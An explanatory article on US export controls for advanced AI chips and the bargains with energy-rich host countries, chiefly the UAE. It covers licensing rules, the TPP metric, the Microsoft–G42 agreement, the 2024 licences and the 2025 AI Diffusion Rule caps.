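# US chip export bargains with energy-rich host countries for AI campuses

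## Chips, export licences and electricity

Under US chip export bargains, the United States allows advanced AI chips to go to countries with plentiful electricity and capital in return for commitments on security, ties with China and investment. The bargains date from 2023, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the main partner. The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. They go into AI campuses, which are sites with several large data centres and their own power supply. American officials care where these campuses are because a large enough one holds frontier compute, meaning enough accelerators in one place to train the most capable AI models or serve them to very large numbers of people.

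### What each side has to trade

In these bargains, the United States offers permission to buy its chips. American companies design the best accelerators, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules and grants export licences, decides which foreign buyers may have them. A buyer that BIS turns down has trouble finding equally good chips elsewhere. A group of American policy scholars visited the UAE in late 2024 and reported their findings in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They judged that China could not match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale, in large part because it could not make enough advanced chips. Emirati officials told them repeatedly that the American lead was the key reason they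 were willing to give up Chinese AI technology. Huawei was already courting the same officials, and if the American lead shrinks, American negotiators can ask for less.

The host country, meaning the country where the data centre stands regardless of who owns or uses the chips, contributes electricity first and also fast construction. CSIS cited forecasts by the consultancy PwC that in 2030 the UAE would be able to generate 26.6 gigawatts (GW) and would consume 21.2 GW at home, leaving 5.4 GW spare. These figures are averages converted from yearly energy totals, so the surplus is presumably smaller on an August afternoon, when air conditioning raises demand. Khazna, a data-centre builder in which the state-linked Abu Dhabi AI company G42 held 60%, planned to finish a 100-megawatt (MW) site in 15 to 18 months.

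Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents how the research group tracks AI data centres, estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion to put in place: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm related to G42, expected to reach $100 billion in assets eventually. At Epoch's prices, all $100 billion would pay for about 2.6 GW.

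### Which chips need a licence

An exporter must first determine whether US export rules cover the chip. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies them to all US-origin items "wherever located", so a chip made in Arizona remains covered after it is installed in Abu Dhabi. Most leading accelerators are made in Taiwan, though, and for those BIS relies on a second provision, the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. Whatever the destination, this rule covers a foreign-made chip of the controlled kind if the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself a product of such technology. Since advanced chip factories depend on American design software and machinery, very few leading accelerators fall outside the rules.

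US controls therefore continue to apply when a chip is moved or changes hands abroad. A company that ships accelerators from Abu Dhabi to Nairobi makes a "reexport", and one that gives them to another firm in Abu Dhabi makes a "transfer (in-country)". Either move may need new permission from BIS, even if no American takes part. The rule imposes a legal requirement but does not physically prevent a shipment.

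The next step is to measure the chip. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because data sheets conventionally count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the manufacturer's advertised speed. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The exporter adds up the results for every processing unit on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest total.

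NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that speeds up arithmetic by skipping zeros in the data. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figure gives the same TPP, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The main control begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, because a buyer could wire together larger numbers of these small, dense chips. All these chips, and the servers that contain them, are legally classed as advanced computing items.

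The last factor is the destination, which BIS sorts into Country Groups, lists of countries that share a level of trust. A:5 is among the most favoured, D:4 lists missile-technology concerns, and D:5 is the arms-embargo list, which includes China. The regulations require a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country. However, as BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule of July 2026, it enforces that requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6. The worldwide requirement is still in the regulations, so BIS could presumably start enforcing it again without writing a new requirement.

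The UAE needed licences for AI chips because it was in Country Group D:4, a US export-control list created over concerns about missile technology. An Emirati official complained to visitors from CSIS of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5 in July 2026 but kept the licence requirement for all buyers there except approved ones.

Whether chips need an export licence depends on the recipient's headquarters as well as the destination. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a licence is required anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by taking delivery in Malaysia. The law firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) points out that this requirement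 is older than the worldwide one and that BIS never suspended it.

BIS attaches a review policy to each kind of licence application, and the policy often matters more than the licence requirement itself. An applicant has a real chance under case-by-case review but will almost certainly fail under a "presumption of denial". BIS can set these policies narrowly. In January 2026, it introduced case-by-case review, on set conditions, for some exports from the United States to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026).

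### Whom a licence names, and what it binds them to

A licence application lists the parties to the deal, and BIS defines each role. The purchaser is the person abroad who agrees to buy. An intermediate consignee, often a freight agent or a bank, takes possession of the goods in transit. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that finally receives them, and the end user is the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" them. One company can fill several roles. In a data-centre deal, an investment fund might be the purchaser, while the company that runs the machines is both ultimate consignee and end user.

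According to BIS's *Issuance of licenses*, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application and its letters of explanation, and licence conditions can narrow it further. The applicant must tell the consignees and end users which conditions apply to them. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* gives the standard wording for every licence, including a statement that BIS relied on what the applicant told it when granting the licence.

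BIS does not usually publish licence conditions, but G42 showed the CSIS visitors documents that listed its own. They included restrictions on dealing with parties on the Entity List (an American list of foreign companies and people subject to special licence requirements), conformity inspections, notice to BIS of any failure to comply, record keeping, and monitoring of computer security. G42 had also voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from an American government catalogue. The two sets may be hard to tell apart in a data centre, but a company that breaks a licence condition commits an export violation, while one that drops a voluntary control may break no export rule.

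The definition of end user fits accelerators poorly. Unlike a machine tool, an accelerator can be used from another continent by someone who rents time on it from a cloud provider. The CSIS paper warned that this remote access allows computing power to be diverted even while the chips stay where they should be. On a plain reading, the tenant "receives" nothing and so is not an end user. BIS can still reach the tenant indirectly, through a condition that requires the operator to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it runs. For Chinese tenants, the rules of November 2026 set a threshold based on the amount of compute.

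### From megawatts to chips

Governments and companies announce campuses in megawatts, but export rules apply to chips, so judging a bargain requires converting between the two. CSIS put the three data centres that G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft in the UAE at 30, 30 and 100 MW, with room for roughly 15,000, 15,000 and 50,000 to 60,000 H100s. That is about 2 kilowatts (kW) a chip, or a little less at the largest site. Elsewhere the same paper equates 500 MW with some 300,000 H100s, or 1.7 kW a chip.

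An H100 itself draws at most 0.7 kW, and the rest goes to everything around it. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to include the processors, memory and networking that the chip needs, which gives what it calls IT power. It then multiplies by 1.2 for the big cloud companies, or by 1.4 for most other operators, to add cooling and other losses, which gives the peak power of the whole site. For an H100, the result is 1.5 to 1.7 kW, so the 2 kW rule was a bit high but not badly wrong.

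It is wrong for newer chips. Those in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 servers draw roughly 1.2 and 1.4 kW each, and the same multiplication gives between 2.5 and 3.4 kW per chip. A Gulf site is probably near the top of that range, since hot days require more cooling.

| Chip | Site power per chip | Chips in 1 GW | Chips in 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.5–2.0 kW | 500,000–680,000 | 2.5–3.4 million |
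| GB200 and GB300 generation | 2.5–3.4 kW | 290,000–400,000 | 1.5–2.0 million |

Although a gigawatt powers fewer of the newer chips, each does roughly two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so together they match about 700,000 to a million H100s. In the table, "gigawatt" is assumed to mean the power of the whole site. If an announcement means IT power alone, the same number of gigawatts can power 20 to 40% more chips.

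Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest operating site it tracks, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with about 824 MW. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A campus with 1 GW of site power would have about 710 to 830 MW of IT power, which is similar to Abilene or a little less. A campus of 5 GW, the full size planned for the Abu Dhabi site agreed in 2025, would have 3.6 to 4.2 GW. That is three to four times as much as New Carlisle and well above the 2,263 MW that Epoch projects for 2028 at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest on its list of planned sites. A 5 GW campus would also use nearly all of the spare electricity that PwC expected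 the UAE to have in 2030.

### Four questions about control

A campus of that size outside the United States raises the issue of allied control, meaning whether the United States and its allies can decide who uses the chips and for what, and can stop that use. The term covers four questions: who owns the chips, who operates them, who may use them, and who can stop their use. People often answer the first and assume the answers to the rest, which is a mistake even inside the United States. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic, a competitor in AI models, as its user.

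In a hypothetical example, the sovereign wealth fund of a friendly host country has bought 350,000 accelerators for a 1 GW campus and holds title to them. An American hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud data centres at very large scale, operates them under contract. Its engineers hold the administrator accounts, install the software and decide which customers to accept. The hyperscaler rents half the capacity to an American AI developer and a quarter to the host's ministries. The rest goes to commercial customers that pass its checks, including a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen.

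The host state owns every chip here, but most of the everyday control is American. The hyperscaler can see who logs in and can close the Singapore company's account within minutes if it has found out about the parent. BIS can put pressure on the hyperscaler, which has a large business at home to lose. BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence under its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, and it can refuse the next shipment. BIS cannot switch the chips off itself. The host government effectively can, by cutting the power or sending police to the gate, but that would stop everyone's work, including the American developer's.

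Now suppose that the American hyperscaler owns the chips and a subsidiary of the sovereign fund operates them. The host then has more control, despite the American ownership, because the people who see the customer list and hold the passwords answer to it. If they let the Singapore company rent ten times as much capacity, the Americans may learn of it late or never, and any penalty from BIS would fall on a firm with few assets within reach of an American court. The two campuses would look the same from above. Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from the fans on its cooling units, but it says that even with a perfect analysis it sometimes cannot tell who is using a data centre, or how much of it.

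## The Microsoft–G42 agreement and the first licences, 2023 to 2024

Until 2023, an Emirati company could buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence, because BIS had aimed its first AI chip controls, in October 2022, at China. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed in a filing that the US government had told it to get licences to sell some A100 and newer H100 products to certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. According to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*, the filing did not make clear which countries.

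That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the requirement general, covering most destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to those destinations. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new destinations included Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, and that the affected products ranged from the H100 down to the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

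The rule was mild for the Gulf on paper. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was strong everywhere, but it warned that it might not get licences, or might not get them in time. Delay hurts a buyer with a data centre to fill almost as much as refusal does, so the licence requirement gave BIS considerable leverage over Gulf buyers.

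### Washington's concern about G42

G42, founded in 2018, was the Emirati buyer that most worried American officials. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. Several G42 executives, including the chief executive, Peng Xiao, had links to DarkMatter, an Emirati hacking and cyberintelligence firm, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. Huawei had supplied much of G42's infrastructure.

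White House officials reportedly raised the company with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023, according to The Washington Institute. That November, The New York Times reported that the Biden administration had pushed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao. Xiao responded two days later at a conference in Abu Dhabi. He said he had not finished reading the article, but confirmed one detail in it, that he had given up his US citizenship to become an Emirati (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*).

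Congress wanted to go further than the administration. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider G42 and its subsidiaries for the Entity List. Gallagher wrote in the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) that documents his committee had seen tied Xiao to a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies, and that these companies gave material support to China's military. The committee also found that G42 still had relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI.

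G42 had already reached an understanding with BIS in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), which relied on people familiar with the talks. Under that understanding, G42 would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures. Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (2024), also drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that in return for selling its Chinese stakes, G42 would have assured access to American technology such as Nvidia's chips.

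### What G42 sold and what it scrapped

A senior G42 representative told the CSIS visitors that the company had "willingly" sold its passive investments in three Chinese companies in November 2023. They were ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and two former Huawei businesses, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. Bloomberg's account of the talks, if correct, suggests that the sales were less voluntary than the representative said. In December, Xiao announced that G42 would also drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, in an interview that Fortune (2023) relayed.

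By February 2024, G42's $10 billion investment arm, the 42X Fund, said it had divested all its holdings in China. The Washington Institute estimated that its ByteDance stake was worth $100 million. Gallagher said he was glad the stake had been sold, Export Compliance Daily reported in *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

The hardware was worth far more. G42 representatives told CSIS that the company had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion of Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, though one of them admitted that a sizable portion had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said that their staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers remove and discard Huawei machines. Microsoft wanted the deal to succeed, so it is not a neutral witness, but its account is firsthand, and the removal of hardware is easier to verify than a change in share ownership.

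The sale of the shares looked less convincing after Bloomberg (2024) reported in July 2024 that a new Abu Dhabi investment company, Lunate, had taken over management of the 42X Fund. The fund had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belonged to International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private firm, Royal Group, owned most of that conglomerate and was also G42's parent, so the Chinese holdings had moved from one of his businesses to another. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this raised questions about whether the deal fit American aims, but it was not clear exactly what G42 had promised to do with the assets. The transfer would be consistent with a promise that G42 would hold no Chinese shares, but not with a promise that covered all of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies.

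The transfer is weak evidence that American technology would leak, because a passive stake in ByteDance does not require an Emirati fund to hand over chips or give ByteDance any right to use a data centre in Abu Dhabi. It is better evidence of how well Sheikh Tahnoon's companies keep promises, and American officials had to rely on such promises for much else. Bloomberg reported doubts at the Pentagon that G42 would ever fully cut its ties with China, and minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee later cited the transfer alongside reports that technology from G42 had helped China's missile programme.

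CSIS gave further reasons for doubt. China had retaliated when other countries removed its equipment but had not publicly complained about G42, which CSIS thought might point to a quiet understanding between Beijing and Abu Dhabi. This is a guess, and China's silence could have other explanations. CSIS's point about the rest of the Emirati economy is stronger. The state-owned telecoms company e& owned 40% of the data-centre builder Khazna, and G42 owned the rest. In February 2024, e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered e&'s data centres. So even if G42 removed all its Huawei servers, it would still co-own Khazna with a Huawei partner.

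Emirati officials were fairly open about the limits of their break with China. One told CSIS that "decoupling" was the right word for sensitive technology, in an isolated part of the economy. Another called a complete break "anathema". The UAE government valued its non-oil trade with China at $82 billion in 2023, and the two countries' air forces exercised together in Xinjiang in July 2024. For the bargain to work, the UAE had to keep sensitive technology isolated from China, but it could keep these other ties.

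### Microsoft's investment in G42

Microsoft and G42 announced their partnership in mid-April 2024. Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, would join G42's board. The companies did not disclose the exact size of the stake (Al-Monitor, 2024). G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two would sell AI and cloud services together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa.

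Microsoft was paying G42 even though the UAE has so much capital of its own. G42 executives told CSIS that they had wanted only a partnership, not money. Microsoft's leaders were drawn by G42's plans for a large geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya, which they saw as a way into markets that Chinese companies might otherwise take. In May 2024, the two companies announced an initial investment of $1 billion in Kenya.

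The New York Times described the investment deal as largely the Biden administration's work. Raimondo travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements for this and other partnerships. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said in June that the deal was generally positive because it offered Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei. According to Lim, Chhabra explained that Washington wanted trusted digital infrastructure in countries where the United States had a strong military or economic presence.

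The board seat gave Smith a vote and a view of G42's affairs, but not control, since Sheikh Tahnoon remained chairman and controlling shareholder. According to The Next Web, outright American ownership of G42 was reportedly under discussion by 2026. Raimondo said the agreement did not authorise the transfer of AI models or of the processors needed to develop AI applications, so Microsoft still had to apply to BIS for whatever it wanted to install.

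### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

The security conditions are in a separate, unpublished document, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The two companies have named the subjects it covers, Microsoft executives described some of its terms to reporters, and The New York Times reported others without identifying its sources. Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, based partly on a May 2024 interview with Smith, gives the fullest account of how Microsoft could enforce the agreement.

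| Reported content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Cyber and physical security, export control and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, know-your-customer checks | Microsoft, which says that both companies must meet or exceed US standards |
| G42 checks who uses Microsoft's technology and does not let Chinese firms train AI models with it | Microsoft executives, to Reuters |
| G42 follows US regulations as they change | Microsoft executives, to Reuters |
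| Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them by arbitration in London | Microsoft, to Reuters |
| G42 stops using Huawei telecoms equipment | The New York Times |
| G42 does not use the technology for surveillance | The New York Times |
| G42 asks permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries | The New York Times |
| Microsoft can audit G42's use of the technology | The New York Times |

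CSIS, citing the news site Semafor, added that the permission to share had to come from Microsoft and that US Defense Department contractors audited the data centres for weaknesses that China might exploit.

It is hard to know exactly what these terms prohibit without the text. G42 works closely with the Emirati security services, so much depends on what counts as surveillance. A ban on tracking dissidents would still allow plenty of police work, while a ban on all security uses would mean losing some of G42's most important customers. "Chinese firm" is just as unclear. It might mean any company with a Chinese parent, as in the BIS rules, or only companies registered in China.

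The know-your-customer term has to cover G42's clients, the part of the business that G42 found hardest to control. Xiao said at the November 2023 conference that G42 could answer for data in its own hands, but lost that control once data or models reached its clients. American regulators had proposed a similar customer-checking rule for cloud companies but had not enacted it, so on this point the contract went further than the law.

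### What "intergovernmental" means here

No government signed the agreement, despite its name. Microsoft calls it a "binding framework between two private companies", developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Raimondo said that she had been briefed extensively and was comfortable with the terms. Reuters reported that each company had to give security assurances to its home government, but that the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement governing transfers of sensitive technology.

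Microsoft is the party that can enforce the agreement against G42. If G42 let a Chinese company train a model on Azure, Microsoft could demand a penalty and take the claim to arbitrators in London, without going through the Emirati courts. Microsoft said it could then seize G42's assets in many countries. This is legally realistic, because courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention. The threat has some force against G42 because it runs data centres and owns shares around the world.

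But Microsoft would have commercial reasons to avoid penalising G42. It owns part of the company, sells through it and rents buildings from its subsidiary, and a public dispute would damage all three relationships. A penalty would also come after the breach and could not retrieve a model that someone had already trained or copied. The main reason to expect Microsoft to act is that it needs export licences from BIS. If it ignored a breach, BIS could refuse its next application, and Microsoft planned to keep applying.

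The US government is not a party to the contract, so it presumably cannot claim the penalties. To enforce a term itself, BIS would have to copy it into a licence, and it could then act only over the items that the licence covers. Commerce told Reuters that export controls would govern any transfer of technology. Smith called the arrangements for government approval "informal" and said it was pretty clear whether Commerce Secretary Raimondo approved. She left office nine months after the deal, and an informal understanding with her did not bind her successor.

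G42 gave its assurances to the Emirati government, whose national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon, was also G42's chairman. This might make compliance easier, since he could order it across both the company and the security services. But it also meant that G42 had no independent regulator in the UAE to catch violations if he decided not to comply.

### Congress and the second phase

The partnership had two planned phases. In the first, according to The New York Times, G42 would use computing power in Microsoft's own data centre in the UAE. The second, The Japan Times (2024) reported, involved transferring export-restricted chips and model weights to the Emirati side. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which determine how it responds. Smith told Reuters that there was no firm timeline.

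Model weights are harder to protect than chips. An inspector can count chips and find some missing, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place. Encryption protects the file in storage, but in 2024 it could not protect the weights while the model was running. Smith thought that promising methods for this were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate, restricted-entry area of the data centre for the chips and weights. BIS licensed the chips, but as of May 2024 no US regulation restricted the export of AI models.

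Most of the objections in Congress came from Republicans who worked on security. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters in May 2024 that Congress had still not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch, and that he doubted the right guardrails were in place against Chinese espionage. Senator Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, had "serious concerns" about how well the Commerce Department was safeguarding advanced American technology, according to The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024). Microsoft later said that it had consulted members of both parties in both houses while drafting the agreement and had adapted it to their suggestions, which could be consistent with McCaul's account because his complaint was about the administration.

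On 10 July, McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor at the China committee, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to ask for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, the military and other parts of the Chinese state. In the letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published, they asked for the assessment to be done before the partnership went any further, and to see the results before any technology, services or research went to G42. They also said that the second phase would need much stronger safeguards than the first.

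McCaul and Moolenaar did not ask Sullivan to cancel the deal. They described productive conversations with Microsoft and said they shared the aim of limiting Chinese influence. But they noted that the UAE's president had recently been in Beijing, reportedly discussing cooperation on AI. They also asserted that G42 and its affiliates still had ties to Chinese-linked entities, some of which were working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They gave no evidence for this assertion in the letter. An intelligence assessment would have been the natural way to test the assertion.

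### The licences of 2024

BIS approved a licence two months later. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* made the approval public in December 2024. Two people familiar with the deal told Axios that the US government had allowed the export of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, and a third said the approval came in September. They could not confirm the type of chip.

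The reported conditions required Microsoft to deny facility access to personnel from D:5 countries, anyone on the Entity List and individuals under Treasury sanctions. For China, the ban covered people physically in the country, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation headquartered there. Nobody could use the site or its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

These conditions were stricter about training a model than about inference, which is running the trained model to answer questions. According to Axios, the restriction on computing applied to training, but it is unclear whether "access to the facility" included remote access. If it meant only entry to the building, a Chinese customer might have been able to rent the chips for inference without breaching these terms, though Microsoft's own rules could still have stopped this. The distinction mattered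 because the three data centres that G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft were meant for inference.

The licence left most control with Microsoft, an American company, which ran the site, decided which customers to accept, answered to BIS for breaches and appears to have owned the chips. Microsoft reported $4.6 billion of capital spending on data centres in the UAE from 2023 to the end of 2025. G42 had a share in the building through Khazna and could use the computing power, but on the reported terms it did not take possession of the machines. This arrangement was much closer to the first phase of the partnership than to the transfer that worried McCaul.

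The quantities were modest too. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed that its licences from the Biden years had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, in a mixture of A100, H100 and H200 chips. (It obtained further licences in September 2025.) Microsoft did not say how it converted one chip into another. BIS's own measure gives a rough idea. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and the H100 one of 15,832, so 21,500 A100s are worth about 6,800 H100s:

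21,500 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 6,800

That many H100s would need 10 to 14 MW of site power, less than half the capacity of one of the 30 MW data centres planned for Microsoft. With more of the older A100s in the mix, the figure could reach about 20 MW. For comparison, CSIS noted that Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly raised money in November 2024 to buy 100,000 H100s for a single site, nearly fifteen times as much computing power. The first licences tested the conditions on a small scale, at a site run by a company against which BIS could easily enforce its rules, so they gave little evidence of how the same conditions would work on a campus of several gigawatts.

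### What the CSIS visitors saw

The best outside account of these arrangements comes from a CSIS delegation that visited the UAE in October 2024. The delegation set up some meetings through its own contacts. The Emirati embassy in Washington helped arrange others and suggested people to meet, whom the delegation could decline. The UAE government paid for some members' travel and accommodation, while the research organisation RAND paid for its own staff. CSIS funded the research and writing from its general funds, and the UAE had no say in the text.

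The paper draws on interviews with senior Emirati officials and executives of Microsoft and G42, G42's documents, and a tour of a 21 MW data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, though this evidence was mostly what the hosts were willing to show. The documents described special checks on customers, with particular attention to those training frontier models. G42 and Microsoft representatives said that the site's security matched normal American commercial standards. The paper reports no evidence to the contrary and says that what was seen appeared consistent with ordinary industry practice, but it states that the claims could not be fully verified.

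Visitors touring a data centre can confirm that it has guards, locked cages and written procedures, but they cannot easily tell whether an administrator has copied his credentials, whether the network is correctly configured or whether the customer on the contract is the one using the chips. CSIS similarly said of the documents that effective cybersecurity often depends on technical details that a list of controls leaves out.

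Even perfect compliance would leave a risk from state intelligence services, because companies design commercial security mainly to protect privacy and keep out criminals, who tend to move on if a target is too difficult. A state intelligence service can spend years on one target, recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. CSIS cited a RAND analysis which concluded that AI companies and cloud providers, in America as well as the UAE, fell well short of the security needed to protect model weights. Chinese hackers had obtained data from top American officials through Microsoft's systems, and a US review board had sharply criticised the company for it shortly before the G42 deal. An Abu Dhabi site that matched the American standard was probably no less secure against ordinary threats than a site in Virginia, but it may have been less safe from China, because many more Chinese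 companies and officials work in the UAE.

G42 thought it was already doing too much. "Our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance," one executive told the visitors, adding that the company was losing customers to competitors without such strict controls. The executive wanted the United States to standardise the requirements and apply them to companies everywhere. The complaint is plausible, because customers may well prefer a data centre with fewer checks, though G42 had an obvious interest in making it and CSIS printed no figures to support it. If only the most cooperative companies bear the cost of compliance, American policy risks pushing some business to places with weaker checks.

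A top G42 executive was prepared to accept other restrictions, such as a rule giving American companies the newest chips for the first six months. Emirati officials mainly wanted clarity from the United States. One told CSIS that the United States made its demands clear to individual companies but had not told the country how to get a better export classification, and that this made the Emirati government hesitant to separate further from China.

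G42's expansion plans depended on the answer. The company hoped to have several gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2027, including sites abroad, and its executives thought they could eventually build around 5 GW in the UAE. They implied that they would look for other partners if Microsoft could not fill the data centres fast enough. Microsoft executives argued that by then their company's cloud would have locked the UAE into American technology. CSIS was somewhat sceptical of this claim.

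## Attempts at a general rule, September 2024 to May 2025

In September 2024, BIS reportedly approved Microsoft's licence for the UAE. That month it also tried to replace such one-off decisions with published conditions by opening its Validated End User (VEU) programme to data centres. BIS already used the programme for companies in China and India that it trusted with certain controlled goods. Once BIS had approved a data centre under the new version, suppliers could ship chips to it without applying for a licence each time. Operators could apply for data centres in any country where AI chip exports required a licence, except D:5 countries.

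### Pre-approved data centres

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required an operator applying for authorization to list its current and potential customers, including tenants that ordinary licence paperwork could miss. The operator also had to disclose any dealings with companies on American blacklists and describe its network and service providers. It had to explain who could enter the building or log in, how it kept banned equipment out of its supply chain, and how much computing power each use required.

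Approved operators had to report every six months on which chips they held, how they were using them and who their customers were. They had to open their records to BIS and accept on-site reviews by American officials, who could also ask to visit before approval. Operators could use the chips only at their own approved sites. BIS could suspend or revoke an approval at any time.

The host government had to promise the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be used safely and securely, a promise missing from the Microsoft–G42 agreement. A committee decided on each application. According to BIS, its members came from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments, and Commerce chaired it.

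This was only partly a general rule, because BIS published its questions but wrote the conditions separately for each applicant in the approval letter. One example it gave was a ban on supplying computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to countries of concern, but it did not publish the thresholds. It expected about ten applications.

Emirati officials still told CSIS that the programme was a promising step towards a more predictable system. But it did not offer the better country classification they had asked for and thought the UAE had earned through its work with the United States on space and nuclear power. One official complained that American export requirements changed too often for real cooperation, adding that "as a partner we need stability".

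### Country groups and chip caps

BIS changed the requirements again within four months. The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for leading AI chips worldwide and relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, often called tiers.

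The favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these places could generally buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain terms. BIS kept its existing strict controls on D:5 countries and Macau. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel and Poland, faced caps.

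The caps depended on who was buying. The last column of the table converts them into H100s at a TPP of 15,832 each.

| Route into a capped country | Limit | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the host government gives security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 |
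| National VEU, open to companies from any country outside D:5 and Macau | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal VEU, open only to companies from the favoured group | 7% of the company's computing power in any one capped country and 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company |

BIS would presume approval for ordinary licences until a country had used up its allocation, and after that it would refuse them. For the UAE, this was stricter than the 2023 rule, under which BIS had presumed approval without a published ceiling. Microsoft's planned 100 MW data centre alone would have used up the UAE's allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for validated companies did not count against the country's total, so Microsoft could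 have avoided the cap by becoming a universal VEU.

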